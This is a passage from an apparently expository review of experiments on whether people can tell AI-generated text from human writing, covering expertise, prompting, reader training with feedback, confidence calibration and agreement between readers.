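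There is one hint that specialist knowledge helps. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* includes a study in which five doctors judged reports on spinal scans, and non-specialists were more likely to find the AI-generated reports indistinguishable from human ones. Scan reports follow professional habits that few outsiders know, which may give specialists an advantage, but five readers are too few to settle the question.

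### Exposure to LLM output

All 19 of Wang and colleagues' readers worked with LLMs, so their results can't show what difference that made. Wang and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Guo and colleagues (2023), which compared eight frequent users of LLMs with nine people who had rarely or never used one. On answers by GPT-3.5, the frequent users scored at least 90% in both English and Chinese, while the others scored 48% and 54%.

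The gap is large, but participants chose whether to use LLMs, and frequent users in early 2023 may also have been better educated or more interested in the task. Frequent use alone also did not guarantee accurate detection. Wang and colleagues describe another test in which six frequent LLM users, all researchers, judged answers from the forum Reddit, and their individual scores ranged from 41% to 94%.

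Among professionals whose work is not about LLMs, there is less evidence on whether experience with the tools helps. In Doru and colleagues' study, readers with at least a little ChatGPT experience were right in 74% of decisions, compared with 67% for those with none. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only seven of the 35 readers had more than a little experience. Hack and colleagues asked the urologists how often they used LLMs but do not report whether the regular users did better.

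Like Russell and colleagues' experts, Wang and colleagues' readers had spent time looking for faults in LLM text, and that may matter more than using LLMs often. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same texts, one at a time, to researchers, editors and casual users with similar education.

### Length and layout

The poor score on Arabic tweets was probably due in part to their short length, but the tweets were also in four dialects, and the reader saw them one at a time. Readers struggled with longer texts too. In another study in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, 20 oral and facial surgeons judged complete manuscripts of about 2,500 words and identified the author correctly 54% of the time. Readers also could not reliably judge Cheng and colleagues' introductions, which were 500 to 600 words long. None of these studies gave the same readers short and long versions of the same texts, so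 the effect of length has not been measured.

Length alone can also be a clue. In the retina study, the doctors' answers had a median of 47 words, while the chatbots' medians ranged from 98 to 240. A rule that called every answer under 70 words human and every longer one AI would have correctly labelled at least three quarters of the doctors' answers and three quarters of each chatbot's. The specialists may not have used such a rule, but because length could explain their 83.1% score, it is weak evidence that they recognised the prose.

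Answer length cannot explain all of the experts' success, because they recognised only 55% of Claude 3's long answers, compared with 62.5% of Gemini's much shorter ones and 72.5% of ChatGPT's. They recognised 90% of the answers by ConsensusGPT, a chatbot that draws on scientific papers. In one answer to a YouTube viewer, it reported 11 eyes in 211 injections and cited the article by author and year, which few doctors would do in a comment thread.

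In two of the studies, a simple feature may explain much of the result: paragraph breaks in the *Youm7* test and word count in the retina test. Hack and colleagues were more careful about such features, but length was still a clue. Human abstracts ranged from 135 to 572 words and AI ones from 241 to 377, so the shortest and longest were all human. The urologists apparently made little use of this.

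### Genre conventions

A genre with strict conventions leaves less room for an author's habits, whether the author is a person or a machine. Casal and Kessler chose abstracts partly for this reason, since linguists have long described them as predictable and full of set phrases. *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (2023) reports a test in which eight experts judged the original abstracts of basic research papers alongside versions ChatGPT wrote from the full text, following each journal's format. The experts were right about 67 of 80 abstracts with four subheadings, 77 of 80 with three, and all 80 with none. These results give some support to the idea that a fixed template makes machine-written text harder to detect, but the formats belonged to different journals, so the papers differed too.

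The best comparison within a language comes from Vietnamese, where readers scored 80% on news summaries and 51% on Wikipedia introductions. Both tests showed texts in pairs and used GPT-4o for the machine-generated ones. The news summaries were easier to tell apart because journalists included dates and places and wrote longer sentences. The Wikipedia introductions were harder because an encyclopaedia has a uniform style that the model had seen many times.

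Language itself may matter less than the low scores in Kazakh or Hindi suggest. In *The detectability paradox* (2026), medical experts judged case reports and medical transcripts in English and French. They averaged 59% in each language and did about equally well on both kinds of text. However, LLMs have plenty of training data in English and French, so this result is weak evidence about Kazakh.

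### Prompts

Wang and colleagues' second round is the clearest test of any of these explanations. The same readers judged texts by the same models in the same kind of test, and only the prompts had changed. Average accuracy on the 13 repeated tests fell from about 88% to 72.5%, even though the readers had gained practice that should have helped them.

The researchers revised the prompts to address each clue. For Arabic news, they asked for a single paragraph, real figures and dates, no formatting code, and uneven spacing, and accuracy on the SANAD collection fell from 100% to 66%. For Hindi news, the new prompt supplied the original article as a reference, and accuracy fell from 85% to 66%. With the formatting gone, the Italian reader had to learn to spot other habits in the models' writing, such as opening articles with "The police…" or "On that night…". The reader needed 10 to 20 examples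 to notice these openings, about 100 to notice that the models avoided the passive, and more than 200 to recognize each model's own style, far more than a teacher with one suspicious essay has.

Some clues remained in texts written with the new prompts. GPT-4o's Arabic articles now included telephone numbers, as requested, but some were fake, such as 123456789. Peer-review summaries still had even paragraphs and a fixed order, and Kazakh entries still lacked local references. The readers had helped write the new prompts from their own lists of clues, so an ordinary student would probably not disguise a text as thoroughly.

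Simpler instructions can also fool teachers. Saarna (2024), in *Identifying Whether a Short Essay was written by a University Student*, told ChatGPT to copy the grammar mistakes of second-language writers, and teachers then identified 54.25% of the essays correctly. Fleckenstein and colleagues prompted ChatGPT with the official scoring descriptions for weak and strong essays. Trainee teachers recognised half of the strong AI essays but only 40% of the weak ones, perhaps because they expected a machine to write well.

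### Newer models

The drop in d′ from 1.5 in 2022 (Gao and colleagues) to 0.3 in 2026 (Hack and colleagues) suggests that machine-generated medical abstracts became much harder to detect, but the later models were also given the whole paper, while ChatGPT had only a title. Only eight of Gao and colleagues' 50 generated abstracts followed the journal's headings, whereas Hack and colleagues gave every abstract the same headings. The readers also came from different professions.

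In the 2023 study of basic-research abstracts, ChatGPT also had the full papers, yet eight experts were right 93% of the time overall. Access to the paper therefore didn't make abstracts undetectable in 2023. Newer models are one plausible reason why abstracts are nearly undetectable now, and different readers are another.

Among models from the same period, the more capable one is not always harder to detect. One Italian reader judged news articles by three models and scored 88% on Anita, a small model adapted for Italian, 99.7% on the much larger Llama 3.1 405B and 100% on GPT-4o. The larger models formatted their articles more consistently, which made them easier to recognise. When the revised prompts banned formatting, the scores fell to 81%, 84% and 85%.

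The finding about Claude deserves more weight because it was repeated. Claude was the hardest chatbot to recognise in both the retina study and the urology study, which were two years and several Claude versions apart, and among the hardest in the ear, nose and throat study. Hack and colleagues describe their two studies as independent, although the same person led both. All three studies tested medical readers on medical texts, and Russell and colleagues' experts, apart from Reader 2, had little trouble recognising Claude's news articles.

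To separate the effect of newer models from the effect of who is reading, a study would have to show both urologists and frequent LLM users abstracts of the same studies generated by older and newer models. Half of the material already exists, because Hack and colleagues published all 60 of their abstracts.

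## Training readers with examples and feedback

The five experts and the 19 language researchers already had their skill before they were tested, so their results don't show whether an ordinary reader can acquire it. Researchers have tried to teach it in a few experiments, either by explaining what to look for or by telling readers after each answer whether they were right. Jiří Milička and three colleagues at Charles University in Prague ran the clearest of these experiments, described in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*.

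### Seventeen pairs of Czech passages

The researchers took 672 texts from a collection of written, spoken and online Czech, gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each, and asked it to continue in the same style. They put about 100 words of the model's continuation beside about 100 words of the real one. They removed formatting characters from both passages, so readers did not see the asterisks that gave away the AI text in Wang and colleagues' Italian test.

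Each of the 254 participants judged 17 randomly chosen pairs of passages, plus three attention-check pairs. For each pair, they said which passage was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how sure they were. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. After every answer, one group saw whether it was right and which label belonged to each passage, but got no explanation and no cues to look for. The other group saw its results only at the end.

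The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for the group without it. These forced-choice scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 and 0.19. Unbiased readers with these sensitivities would be right about 61% and 54% of the time when judging single texts. The gain is real but would hardly help a teacher. If 5% of essays were AI-generated, about 8% of a trained reader's accusations would be correct, compared with 6% of an untrained reader's.

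The average understates what people had learned by the end, because it includes the early pairs. In the feedback group, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each trial, while in the other group they did not rise. If the improvement was steady, accuracy rose from around 55% on the first pair to around 75% on the last, where d′ would be about 0.95. The raw results are too noisy to confirm the shape of that learning curve, because each point is based on about 130 answers and has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The experiment also ended too early to show whether the gains were levelling off.

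People who see their score after every answer may also improve because they try harder. Effort probably isn't the main explanation, though, because a cash bonus didn't make Jakesch and colleagues' readers of dating profiles more accurate, and the Czech readers who got feedback also changed which cues they relied on.

### What the readers stopped believing

Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one, much as readers of short stories seem to have credited the better story to a person. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times higher when the human passage seemed easier, compared with 3.4 times higher with feedback.

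Those odds imply, roughly, that both groups were right more than 80% of the time when the human passage seemed easier to read. When the AI passage seemed easier to read, accuracy was about 43% without feedback and about 58% with it. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from pairs in which the AI passage seemed easier to read.

Readers could learn more from feedback in the Czech test than on Jakesch and colleagues' online profiles, where feedback didn't help and even a simple rule based on the useful cues was right only 58.8% of the time. In the Czech test, always picking the harder passage as the human one would have been right about 70% of the time, better than the feedback group's average. The Czech readers also saw both passages labelled side by side, which makes a difference easier to notice than feedback on a single profile does.

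The evidence that readers gave up their ideas about style is weaker. Milička and colleagues scored the passages on eight dimensions of style that linguists use for Czech. Readers without feedback did better when the AI passage was more static than the human one (heavier in nouns than in verbs), sounded more prepared than spontaneous, was more cohesive, and covered more topics. They apparently expected a machine to sound like an official document. With feedback, none of these four differences had a statistically significant effect, and the researchers conclude that the readers had learned not to rely on them.

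However, the effect of a prepared style was almost the same size in the two groups (−0.33 without feedback and −0.28 with it, in log odds). It was not statistically significant with feedback, mostly because that estimate was less certain. The effect of a static style shrank from −0.30 to −0.08, but a change of that size could be chance. The change in how readers used readability is less likely to be chance.

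Readers who received feedback did slightly better when the AI passage was less specific than the human one, while the other group did not. The finding is plausible, since Wang and colleagues' readers also noticed that human texts were more concrete. But it only just reached significance, and eight tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

Feedback also seems to have helped people who had mistaken ideas about AI writing. Several participants in the group without feedback were wrong on most pairs, presumably because they stuck to a mistaken rule, and the feedback group had no such cluster. Without feedback, participants who agreed that AI writes grammatically did better, but with feedback this belief made no difference. Feedback also made readers more often right when they felt sure.

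### Earlier training, on older models

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers had already tried to teach people to detect machine-generated text. The models they used are out of date, but the experiments show how much the teaching method matters.

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), crowd workers did poorly at telling GPT-2 passages from human-written ones. Half the passages were human-written, but over 70% of the workers' "definitely" answers were "definitely human". The researchers replaced the crowd workers with a group they call expert raters, who were right more than 70% of the time on the longest excerpts.

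Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether a few minutes of training would do the same for crowd workers reading GPT-3. Their texts were stories, local news articles and recipes, each a little over 100 words long. Untrained readers were right 57.9% of the time on GPT-2 and 49.9% on GPT-3. The researchers then gave new groups of readers one of three kinds of training before they judged five texts each:

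- Some read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to be misled by grammar, spelling or style.
- Some judged three practice texts, and after each one saw the answer with a short explanation.
- Some did the same with three pairs, each made up of a human text and a machine text with the same opening.

The table averages the three genres. The false alarm rates follow from how often readers answered "human".

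| Training | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% | 50% | 0.0 |
| Instructions | 39% | 35% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Three examples | 50% | 39% | 55% | 0.3 |
| Three pairs | 50% | 45% | 53% | 0.1 |

Only the three examples made a statistically significant difference, and only when the researchers pooled the genres. With them, accuracy was 9 percentage points higher for stories, 6 for recipes and 2 for news. Much of the effect of training was to make readers suspect more texts. Readers who had practised on pairs caught 14 points more of the machine-generated texts than untrained readers, but also wrongly flagged 10 points more of the human ones. Examples also raised readers' confidence much more than their accuracy, with the share of "definitely" answers rising from about half to about 65%.

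Training with examples shifted readers' attention from form to content. In a sample of explanations from untrained readers, 47% of the comments were about form, such as spelling and tone, and 25% were about content. After training with examples, 33% were about form and 50% about content. Clark and colleagues thought content was a better basis for judgement, since GPT-3 was already fluent and its mistakes were mostly in meaning.

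Crowd workers reached 55% in 2021 after three practice texts, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* wrongly gives that figure as the limit of training. It is closer to the Czech result than it looks, because the Czech readers took the easier kind of test. In terms of d′, the three practice texts added about 0.25 and the feedback on 17 pairs added about 0.36.

### A game of spotting the join

Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, gave people far more practice by turning detection into a game. Players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. The first sentence came from a real document, and at some point a model, usually a version of GPT-2, took over and wrote the rest. Players had to identify the first sentence the model wrote. A correct guess earned five points, a late guess earned one point less for each sentence of delay, and an early guess earned nothing.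 After each round, the game showed which sentences the model had written.

The players were about 240 students on an artificial intelligence course. They found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points out of 5 a round, compared with 10% and 1.31 points for guessing. Even in the rounds where the passage switched to an unrelated news article, which the researchers expected players to notice easily, the average score was only 2.75.

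Students in one section of the course received a fixed amount of extra credit for 30 minutes of play. Students in the other earned credit in proportion to their scores and received a detailed guide with a list of typical machine errors, annotated examples and advice. In the second section, scores rose as students played more rounds (a correlation of 0.42), but in the first they did not (−0.06).

Both groups saw the right answer after every round, so feedback alone was not enough here. The second group also had the guide, a reason to care, and more practice (148 rounds per player, compared with 46), and the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the rise may come from weaker players giving up, since only persistent students played the later rounds. Overall, the second group scored only slightly higher, with 2.13 points a round compared with 1.97 for the first.

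Dugan and colleagues found that having read the guide predicted a player's score better than any other answer in their exit survey. The advantage was slight, though, and students who read guides may be more careful in general. The rewards also led some players to always choose the last option, which earned points without effort, and the researchers had to discard 3,694 answers from long runs of identical guesses.

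Scores varied widely, and some players averaged more than 3.8 points over at least 20 rounds, nearly twice the typical score. The top tenth of players also agreed with one another more than players in general did, which suggests that they had noticed the same things. The most useful reasons for suspecting a sentence were that it broke common sense, was irrelevant to what came before, or contradicted it. Players who gave one of these reasons earned about 2.5 points a round, compared with 1.8 for those who cited bad grammar.

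### Whether using AI is a kind of training

The evidence is mixed on whether using a chatbot every day helps people detect AI text. It should help if people learn from seeing many labelled examples, because users always know who wrote the answers. The experts tested by Russell and colleagues fit that idea, but among the Czech readers, frequent LLM use made no significant difference, even for those who received feedback.

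Other evidence on whether familiarity with LLMs helps is also mixed. In Guo and colleagues' study, frequent LLM users far outscored people who had rarely or never used one. In the sentence game, students who knew GPT-2 and GPT-3 well did no better than students who had never heard of them, although few people in 2021 had read much of either model's output.

The Czech question about frequency covered any use of AI, but participants also rated how strongly they agreed that they preferred to avoid AI when writing texts that mattered to them. In the feedback group, people who agreed more strongly did slightly better, with odds about 13% higher for each step on a seven-point scale. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Russell and colleagues' finding. However, this was one of nine such items, and the other group showed no such effect, so the result may well be due to chance.

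Milička and colleagues recruited their Czech participants mostly from a university's pool of volunteers and kept everyone who passed the attention checks. Russell and colleagues kept only people who scored highly, so their results can't show that writing with LLMs made the experts good at detection. Milička and colleagues assigned feedback at random, so their study gives stronger evidence about cause, though the effect it found was much smaller.

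Length accounts for only part of the gap in scores. The GPT-4o articles in Russell and colleagues' first experiment averaged about 625 words, six times the length of the Czech passages. If every extra sentence gave readers independent evidence, d′ would grow with the square root of length, and the trained Czech readers' d′ of 0.55 would rise to about 1.4 on a full article. The real increase would be smaller because an article repeats the same habits. The experts' d′ on those articles was about 3.3.

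*Show, Don't TELL* equates the two results and suggests that the experts' experience may have been a form of informal training. That is a reasonable guess, but someone who edits a chatbot's drafts sees only text they already know is AI-generated, and never learns which human writers they would have wrongly accused. The Czech readers held a mistaken belief about readable prose however often they used AI, and began to drop it only after being told they were wrong. Nobody appears to have tested the idea directly by randomly assigning people to edit LLM drafts for a few weeks.

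### Whether the skill lasts

Milička and colleagues trained and tested people in a single session, using text from one version of one model. They didn't measure whether participants kept the skill a week later or could apply it to text by Claude.

Evidence from a related task suggests that gains from training may not last. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed their answers with an AI system. Participants did better while they had the system's help, but did not build a lasting ability to judge unaided. The Czech readers may remember what they learned for longer, because they had to work out their own cues instead of relying on an assistant.

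Long sessions may not help either. Loth and colleagues report that readers of news fragments improved over their first 15 to 20 judgements and got worse after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake". Half of the participants judged 12 fragments or fewer, and nearly all the fragments were machine-generated, so the study is weak evidence for both learning and fatigue.

Training may not prepare readers for the next model, because earlier lessons are already out of date. In 2021, Clark and colleagues told readers not to be misled by grammar and style. Three years later, Russell and colleagues' experts relied on vocabulary more than on anything else, and took flawless grammar as a sign of AI. Lapses of logic were the most useful cues in the sentence game, but later models make them much less often. In Penn Engineering's *Can Humans Learn To Spot Fake Text?*, Liam Dugan says that the errors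 "have evolved and will continue to evolve", so people will have to keep training and use detection software as a supplement.

What the Czech readers learned about readability could become outdated in the same way. Desai and colleagues cite evidence from 2026 that leading models now share a dense style that people find harder to read. A reader who had concluded from GPT-4o that smooth prose comes from machines would make systematic mistakes on these models, as Reader 3 did with informal prose. But the trained Czech readers don't seem to have drawn that conclusion. By the same rough calculation as before, they took the easier passage for the human one a little over half the time, compared with about two thirds of the time for the untrained group. On average they had stopped treating easy prose as a sign of a human writer, but hadn't started treating it as a sign of a machine. That should do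 less harm on a new model than learning a rule that is only temporarily true.

No study from 2026 appears to have trained readers on text, and the nearest work is on images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on telling real pictures from AI-generated ones. According to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way*, the analysts had judged about 73% of images correctly beforehand. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because they became less likely to mistake a real image for an AI-generated one. On real images, they improved by 14.2 points. Clark and colleagues' training instead made readers of text, who began by trusting too much, more likely to judge a text machine-generated.

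Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) report in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* that teaching people to look for particular flaws in fake faces has mostly failed, so they trained people's overall impressions instead. The Czech feedback was somewhat similar, since it named no cues and left readers to form their own sense of the difference. Teaching a list of AI words is closer to teaching a list of flaws, and Reader 2's trouble with Claude shows that such a list can fail when it no longer fits the text.

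Researchers have proposed turning both approaches into teaching tools. *Show, Don't TELL* suggests that readers could learn from a detector that explains its verdicts, and Milička and colleagues suggest that teachers could practise with their public software. Researchers could also use that software to run the missing test of whether training lasts and carries over to newer models, by training readers on GPT-4o and bringing them back a month later to judge text by a newer model.

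## How confidence relates to accuracy

A school or journal that asks readers whether a text is AI-generated has reason to act on firm verdicts and ignore hesitant ones only if the firm ones are right more often. Many detection experiments also asked readers how sure they were, and most of the results suggest that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

### What it means to be too sure

Suppose four readers each judge 100 texts. Each says "60% sure" for 50 texts and "80% sure" for the other 50, so their average confidence is 70%.

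| Reader | Right when 60% sure | Right when 80% sure | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 70% |
| B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% |
| C | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50% |
| D | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50% |

Overconfidence is the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. Readers C and D are overconfident by 20 percentage points, while A and B are not overconfident.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Reader A is perfectly calibrated. Reader B has the right average confidence but is miscalibrated, because B is underconfident in hesitant answers and overconfident in firm ones.

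Resolution is the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Reader C is too sure at both levels, but C's firm answers are still right more often than the hesitant ones, so C's confidence is useful to someone who knows C's record. Reader B's firm and hesitant answers are equally accurate. Reader D has negative resolution because D's firm answers are right less often than the hesitant ones.

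Resolution is also called metacognitive sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which is about AI systems that advise people, measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means no resolution. Reader A scores 0.62, B 0.50, C 0.60 and D 0.40.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes meta-d′, a measure that links resolution to sensitivity. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the reader's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the reader's actual d′ shows how much of the information behind the answers also reaches the confidence ratings. On this model, a reader who can't tell the texts apart has no basis for being surer of one answer than another, so we should not expect useful confidence from readers who score at chance.

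### Teachers' confidence

Fleckenstein and colleagues asked teachers to rate their confidence from 50% ("I guessed") to 100% ("very sure"), so the ratings can be compared with their accuracy. On average, the trainee teachers were 77% sure and right 49% of the time, while the experienced teachers were 80% sure and right 55% of the time. The trainees were no surer when they were right than when they were wrong.

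The next table shows how the experienced teachers' confidence was misplaced. It combines the study's counts of their answers with its statistical model of their confidence.

| Verdict | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Weak essay, "a pupil wrote it" | 83% | 48% |
| Strong essay, "a pupil wrote it" | 80% | 64% |
| Weak essay, "AI wrote it" | 74% | 39% |
| Strong essay, "AI wrote it" | 77% | 64% |

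The 200 teachers in Fleckenstein and colleagues' study were most confident when they attributed a weak essay to a pupil, but slightly more than half of those judgements were wrong. The study used only one weak ChatGPT essay, which 89% of the teachers took for a pupil's work, and fewer might have misjudged a different one. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that experienced teachers may not realise that a chatbot can write badly on request.

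Both groups were less sure when they answered "AI". This caution is sensible if a wrong answer could lead to a false accusation, but the experienced teachers were still about 75% sure when they mistook human writing for AI.

Waltzer, Cox and Heyman (2023), in *Testing the Ability of Teachers and Students to Differentiate between Essays Generated*, measured confidence in three ways. Before the test, 69 high school teachers and 140 pupils rated their ability to tell ChatGPT's essays from pupils' own work. They then judged six pairs of essays and rated their confidence after each pair. At the end, they estimated how many they had got right. None of these measures predicted accuracy (p = .760, .490 and .330).

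The ratings before and after the test are weak evidence, because a score out of six is a poor measure of anyone's skill. A person who is right 65% of the time in the long run could easily score three or five. The ratings for individual pairs are better evidence, since they cover 1,254 answers.

### Urologists' confidence

The eight urologists in the study by Hack and colleagues rated their confidence from 1 to 5 for each abstract.

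| Confidence | Judgements | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not confident at all) | 9 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 62 | 58.1% |
| 3 | 133 | 49.6% |
| 4 | 203 | 49.8% |
| 5 (extremely confident) | 59 | 61.0% |

Confidence did not predict accuracy (p = .749). The 262 judgements with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 were right 52% of the time, and the other 204 were right 53% of the time. Judgements at the highest confidence level were right 61% of the time, but the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the difference may be due to chance. Hack and colleagues report the same result from their study of ear, nose and throat abstracts, in which some clinicians were highly confident of wrong answers.

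### Confidence among the five experts

Russell and colleagues published average confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for their first four experiments. The table shows these ratings beside the average accuracy of the individual readers.

| Readers | AI articles by | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four non-experts | GPT-4o | 4.03 | 52.5% |
| Five experts | GPT-4o | 4.39 | 94.7% |
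| Five experts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.38 | 92.0% |
| Five experts | GPT-4o, reworded | 4.48 | 95.3% |
| Five experts | o1-pro | 4.21 | 88.0% |

On the same 60 articles, the experts were 42 percentage points more accurate than the non-experts but rated their confidence only 0.36 points higher on a 5-point scale. The ratings don't correspond to percentages, so we can't calculate exactly how overconfident the non-experts were. If 1 meant 50% sure, 5 meant 100% sure and the steps were equal, the non-experts' average of 4.03 would mean 88% sure. An institution that chose readers by how confident they sounded could easily pick a non-expert.

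The four experiments had the same order whether ranked by the experts' average confidence or by their accuracy. If confidence and accuracy were unrelated, the two rankings would match by chance only once in 24 times. The experts received no feedback, so they must have noticed for themselves that o1-pro's articles were harder to judge.

The experts' confidence fell again on the disguised articles. They gave the lowest confidence rating to 15.1% of their 300 judgements. Some doubt was justified, because individual accuracy had fallen to 83.3%, but the majority vote was right about all 60 articles. A panel can be right even when its members are hesitant, because several weak impressions that agree add up to strong evidence.

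The five readers' average confidence does not show whether Reader 3, who missed 25 of the 30 articles by o1-pro, became less sure. If the other four readers were as confident as in the first experiment, Reader 3's average confidence must have dropped to about 3.5, which would have been a useful warning. If all five readers' confidence fell equally, Reader 3 was almost as sure as before.

### When the surest answers are the worst

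Milička and colleagues found that Czech readers who received no feedback were less accurate when they were more confident. For each step up the seven-point confidence scale, the odds of a right answer fell by about 13% (−0.137 in log odds, p = .005). Given the group's average accuracy of 55.4%, this implies that readers were right about 66% of the time when least confident and 46% when most confident. These figures are rough because the statistical model includes other factors, but raw accuracy also fell below 50% at the highest confidence level.

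Readers who notice no difference between two passages should have zero resolution. For their resolution to be negative, meaning that they are less accurate when more confident, they must notice a real difference and misinterpret it. Many of the Czech readers believed that the easier passage was the human one, so a machine-generated passage that read very smoothly may have made them both confident and wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the statistical model already controlled for which passage each reader found easier. The readers' other mistaken beliefs, or the size of the difference in readability, may explain the rest.

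Feedback removed this pattern. In the group that learned the answer after each pair, the odds of being right rose by about 9% with each step of confidence. That rise was not statistically significant (p = .086), but the two groups' slopes differed significantly (p ≈ .001). The same rough calculation puts accuracy at about 58% at the lowest confidence level and 71% at the highest.

Feedback changed which answers readers were confident in but barely changed their average confidence, which was 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. By contrast, Clark and colleagues' three practice texts mainly made readers more confident, perhaps because three answers are enough to form a theory but too few to test it.

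In a Japanese survey, *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, 403 people judged one text from each of seven AI systems and one by a person. The text by OpenAI's o1 passed as human most often, fooling 59.3% of readers, while only 45.2% recognised the human text. Although most readers misjudged o1's text, they were surer of their verdicts on it than on GPT-4o's, with odds of a higher confidence rating about 1.4 times as great. Because the survey used only one text per system, this result may reflect the particular text and not the model. Still, the typical confidence rating for the AI texts was "not very confident".

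### When certainty is worth something

Confidence can be informative in other kinds of judgement. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether lay people could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones that might serve as legal evidence. Their accuracy rose from about 30% at level 2 of a seven-point confidence scale to 82% at level 7. The paper describes their confidence as well calibrated, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 20 percentage points. Like Reader C in the invented example, the participants had good resolution but poor calibration. Text may differ because some fake photographs contain an obvious flaw that justifies certainty, while a single suspicious word in an article rarely does.

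Waltzer and colleagues summarise eyewitness research as showing that a witness's confidence is closely related to accuracy the first time the witness picks a suspect from an unbiased police line-up. The relationship is much weaker in later identifications or when the line-up is biased. By analogy, a teacher's first impression of an essay should be more reliable than a second reading after a colleague has called it suspicious. Checking only the essays of pupils with a history of cheating is similar to using a biased line-up.

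These conditions don't guarantee that confidence will be informative. The urologists and the Czech readers were judging texts for the first time and had no reason to suspect one text more than another, but their confidence was still useless or misleading. The Czech experiment suggests that readers also need to find out when they are wrong.

In ordinary work, experts rarely find out whether their judgments were right. A teacher may hear a confession from a pupil who used a chatbot, but never find out about the AI essays that passed as pupils' work. If a wrongly accused pupil protests, the teacher may not believe the pupil. This feedback confirms suspicions more often than it corrects them, so a teacher could become more confident over the years without becoming more accurate. Forensic examiners have a similar problem, because their casework seldom reveals the true answer.

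An editor should give a reader's firm verdict no more weight than a hesitant one unless there is a test record of how often that reader was right at each level of confidence. With such a record, even an overconfident reader's ratings are useful. For example, if a reader was right 60% of the time when claiming to be 80% sure, the editor can treat that reader's "80% sure" as 60%.

A record of how often a reader is right at each level of confidence takes many judgements to build. If a reader is right 90% of the time when very sure, it takes about 140 very sure answers to estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points. The record also applies only to similar texts and models, as Reader 3's results on Claude and o1-pro show.

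A smaller share of a reader's flags are correct when AI-generated texts are rare, so a reader who is well calibrated in a test where half the texts are AI-generated can be badly overconfident in a school where only a few are.

### Agreement between readers

An institution without a test record can still ask several readers and see whether they agree. Researchers often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

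κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of texts on which two readers give the same label. Pₑ is the share expected if everyone assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The urologists answered "human" 52% of the time, "AI" 45% and "unsure" 3%. At those rates, two urologists would agree by chance about 47.5% of the time (Pₑ, the sum of the squared proportions). They actually agreed about 47.0% of the time, so κ was −0.009, which is not significantly different from zero (p = .674).

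The urologists disagreed with each other 53% of the time. When two readers give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy could not have been higher than about 73%. This disagreement alone would have shown that the panel was unreliable, even to someone who didn't know who wrote the abstracts. Their actual accuracy was lower, and even 73% is too low to justify accusing anyone.

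Readers who are nearly always right must agree with one another. If half the texts are AI-generated, and readers favour neither answer, make independent mistakes and are each right with probability p, then κ is (2p − 1)². That is 0.80 for readers as accurate as the five experts on GPT-4o's articles, 0.16 for readers who are right 70% of the time, and almost zero for readers close to chance. Jakesch and colleagues' readers of online profiles had a κ of 0.07, far higher than this formula predicts for people so close to chance, because they shared mistaken ideas.

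High agreement is therefore harder to interpret than low agreement. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) reports a κ of 0.54 for judgements of who wrote a set of Hindi texts. By the same formula, annotators who were each right about 87% of the time would produce that κ, but less accurate annotators who shared a wrong rule could also produce it.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters judged which survey answers were LLM-generated. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.718 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to κ. They agreed less on how polished (0.629) or detailed (0.470) the answers were, though the researchers had expected those ratings to be more objective. But the raters accepted answers from 11 participants whom the study's other checks had flagged, and suspected six whom those checks had passed. The raters' agreement with each other doesn't show whether they or the checks were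 right about these 17 people.

In the worst case, readers agree on the wrong answer. Two of Fleckenstein and colleagues' experienced teachers, chosen at random, would have agreed about who wrote the weak ChatGPT essay 80% of the time, and when they agreed, they would almost always have attributed it to a pupil. A panel of such teachers would have been confident and nearly unanimous in that mistake.

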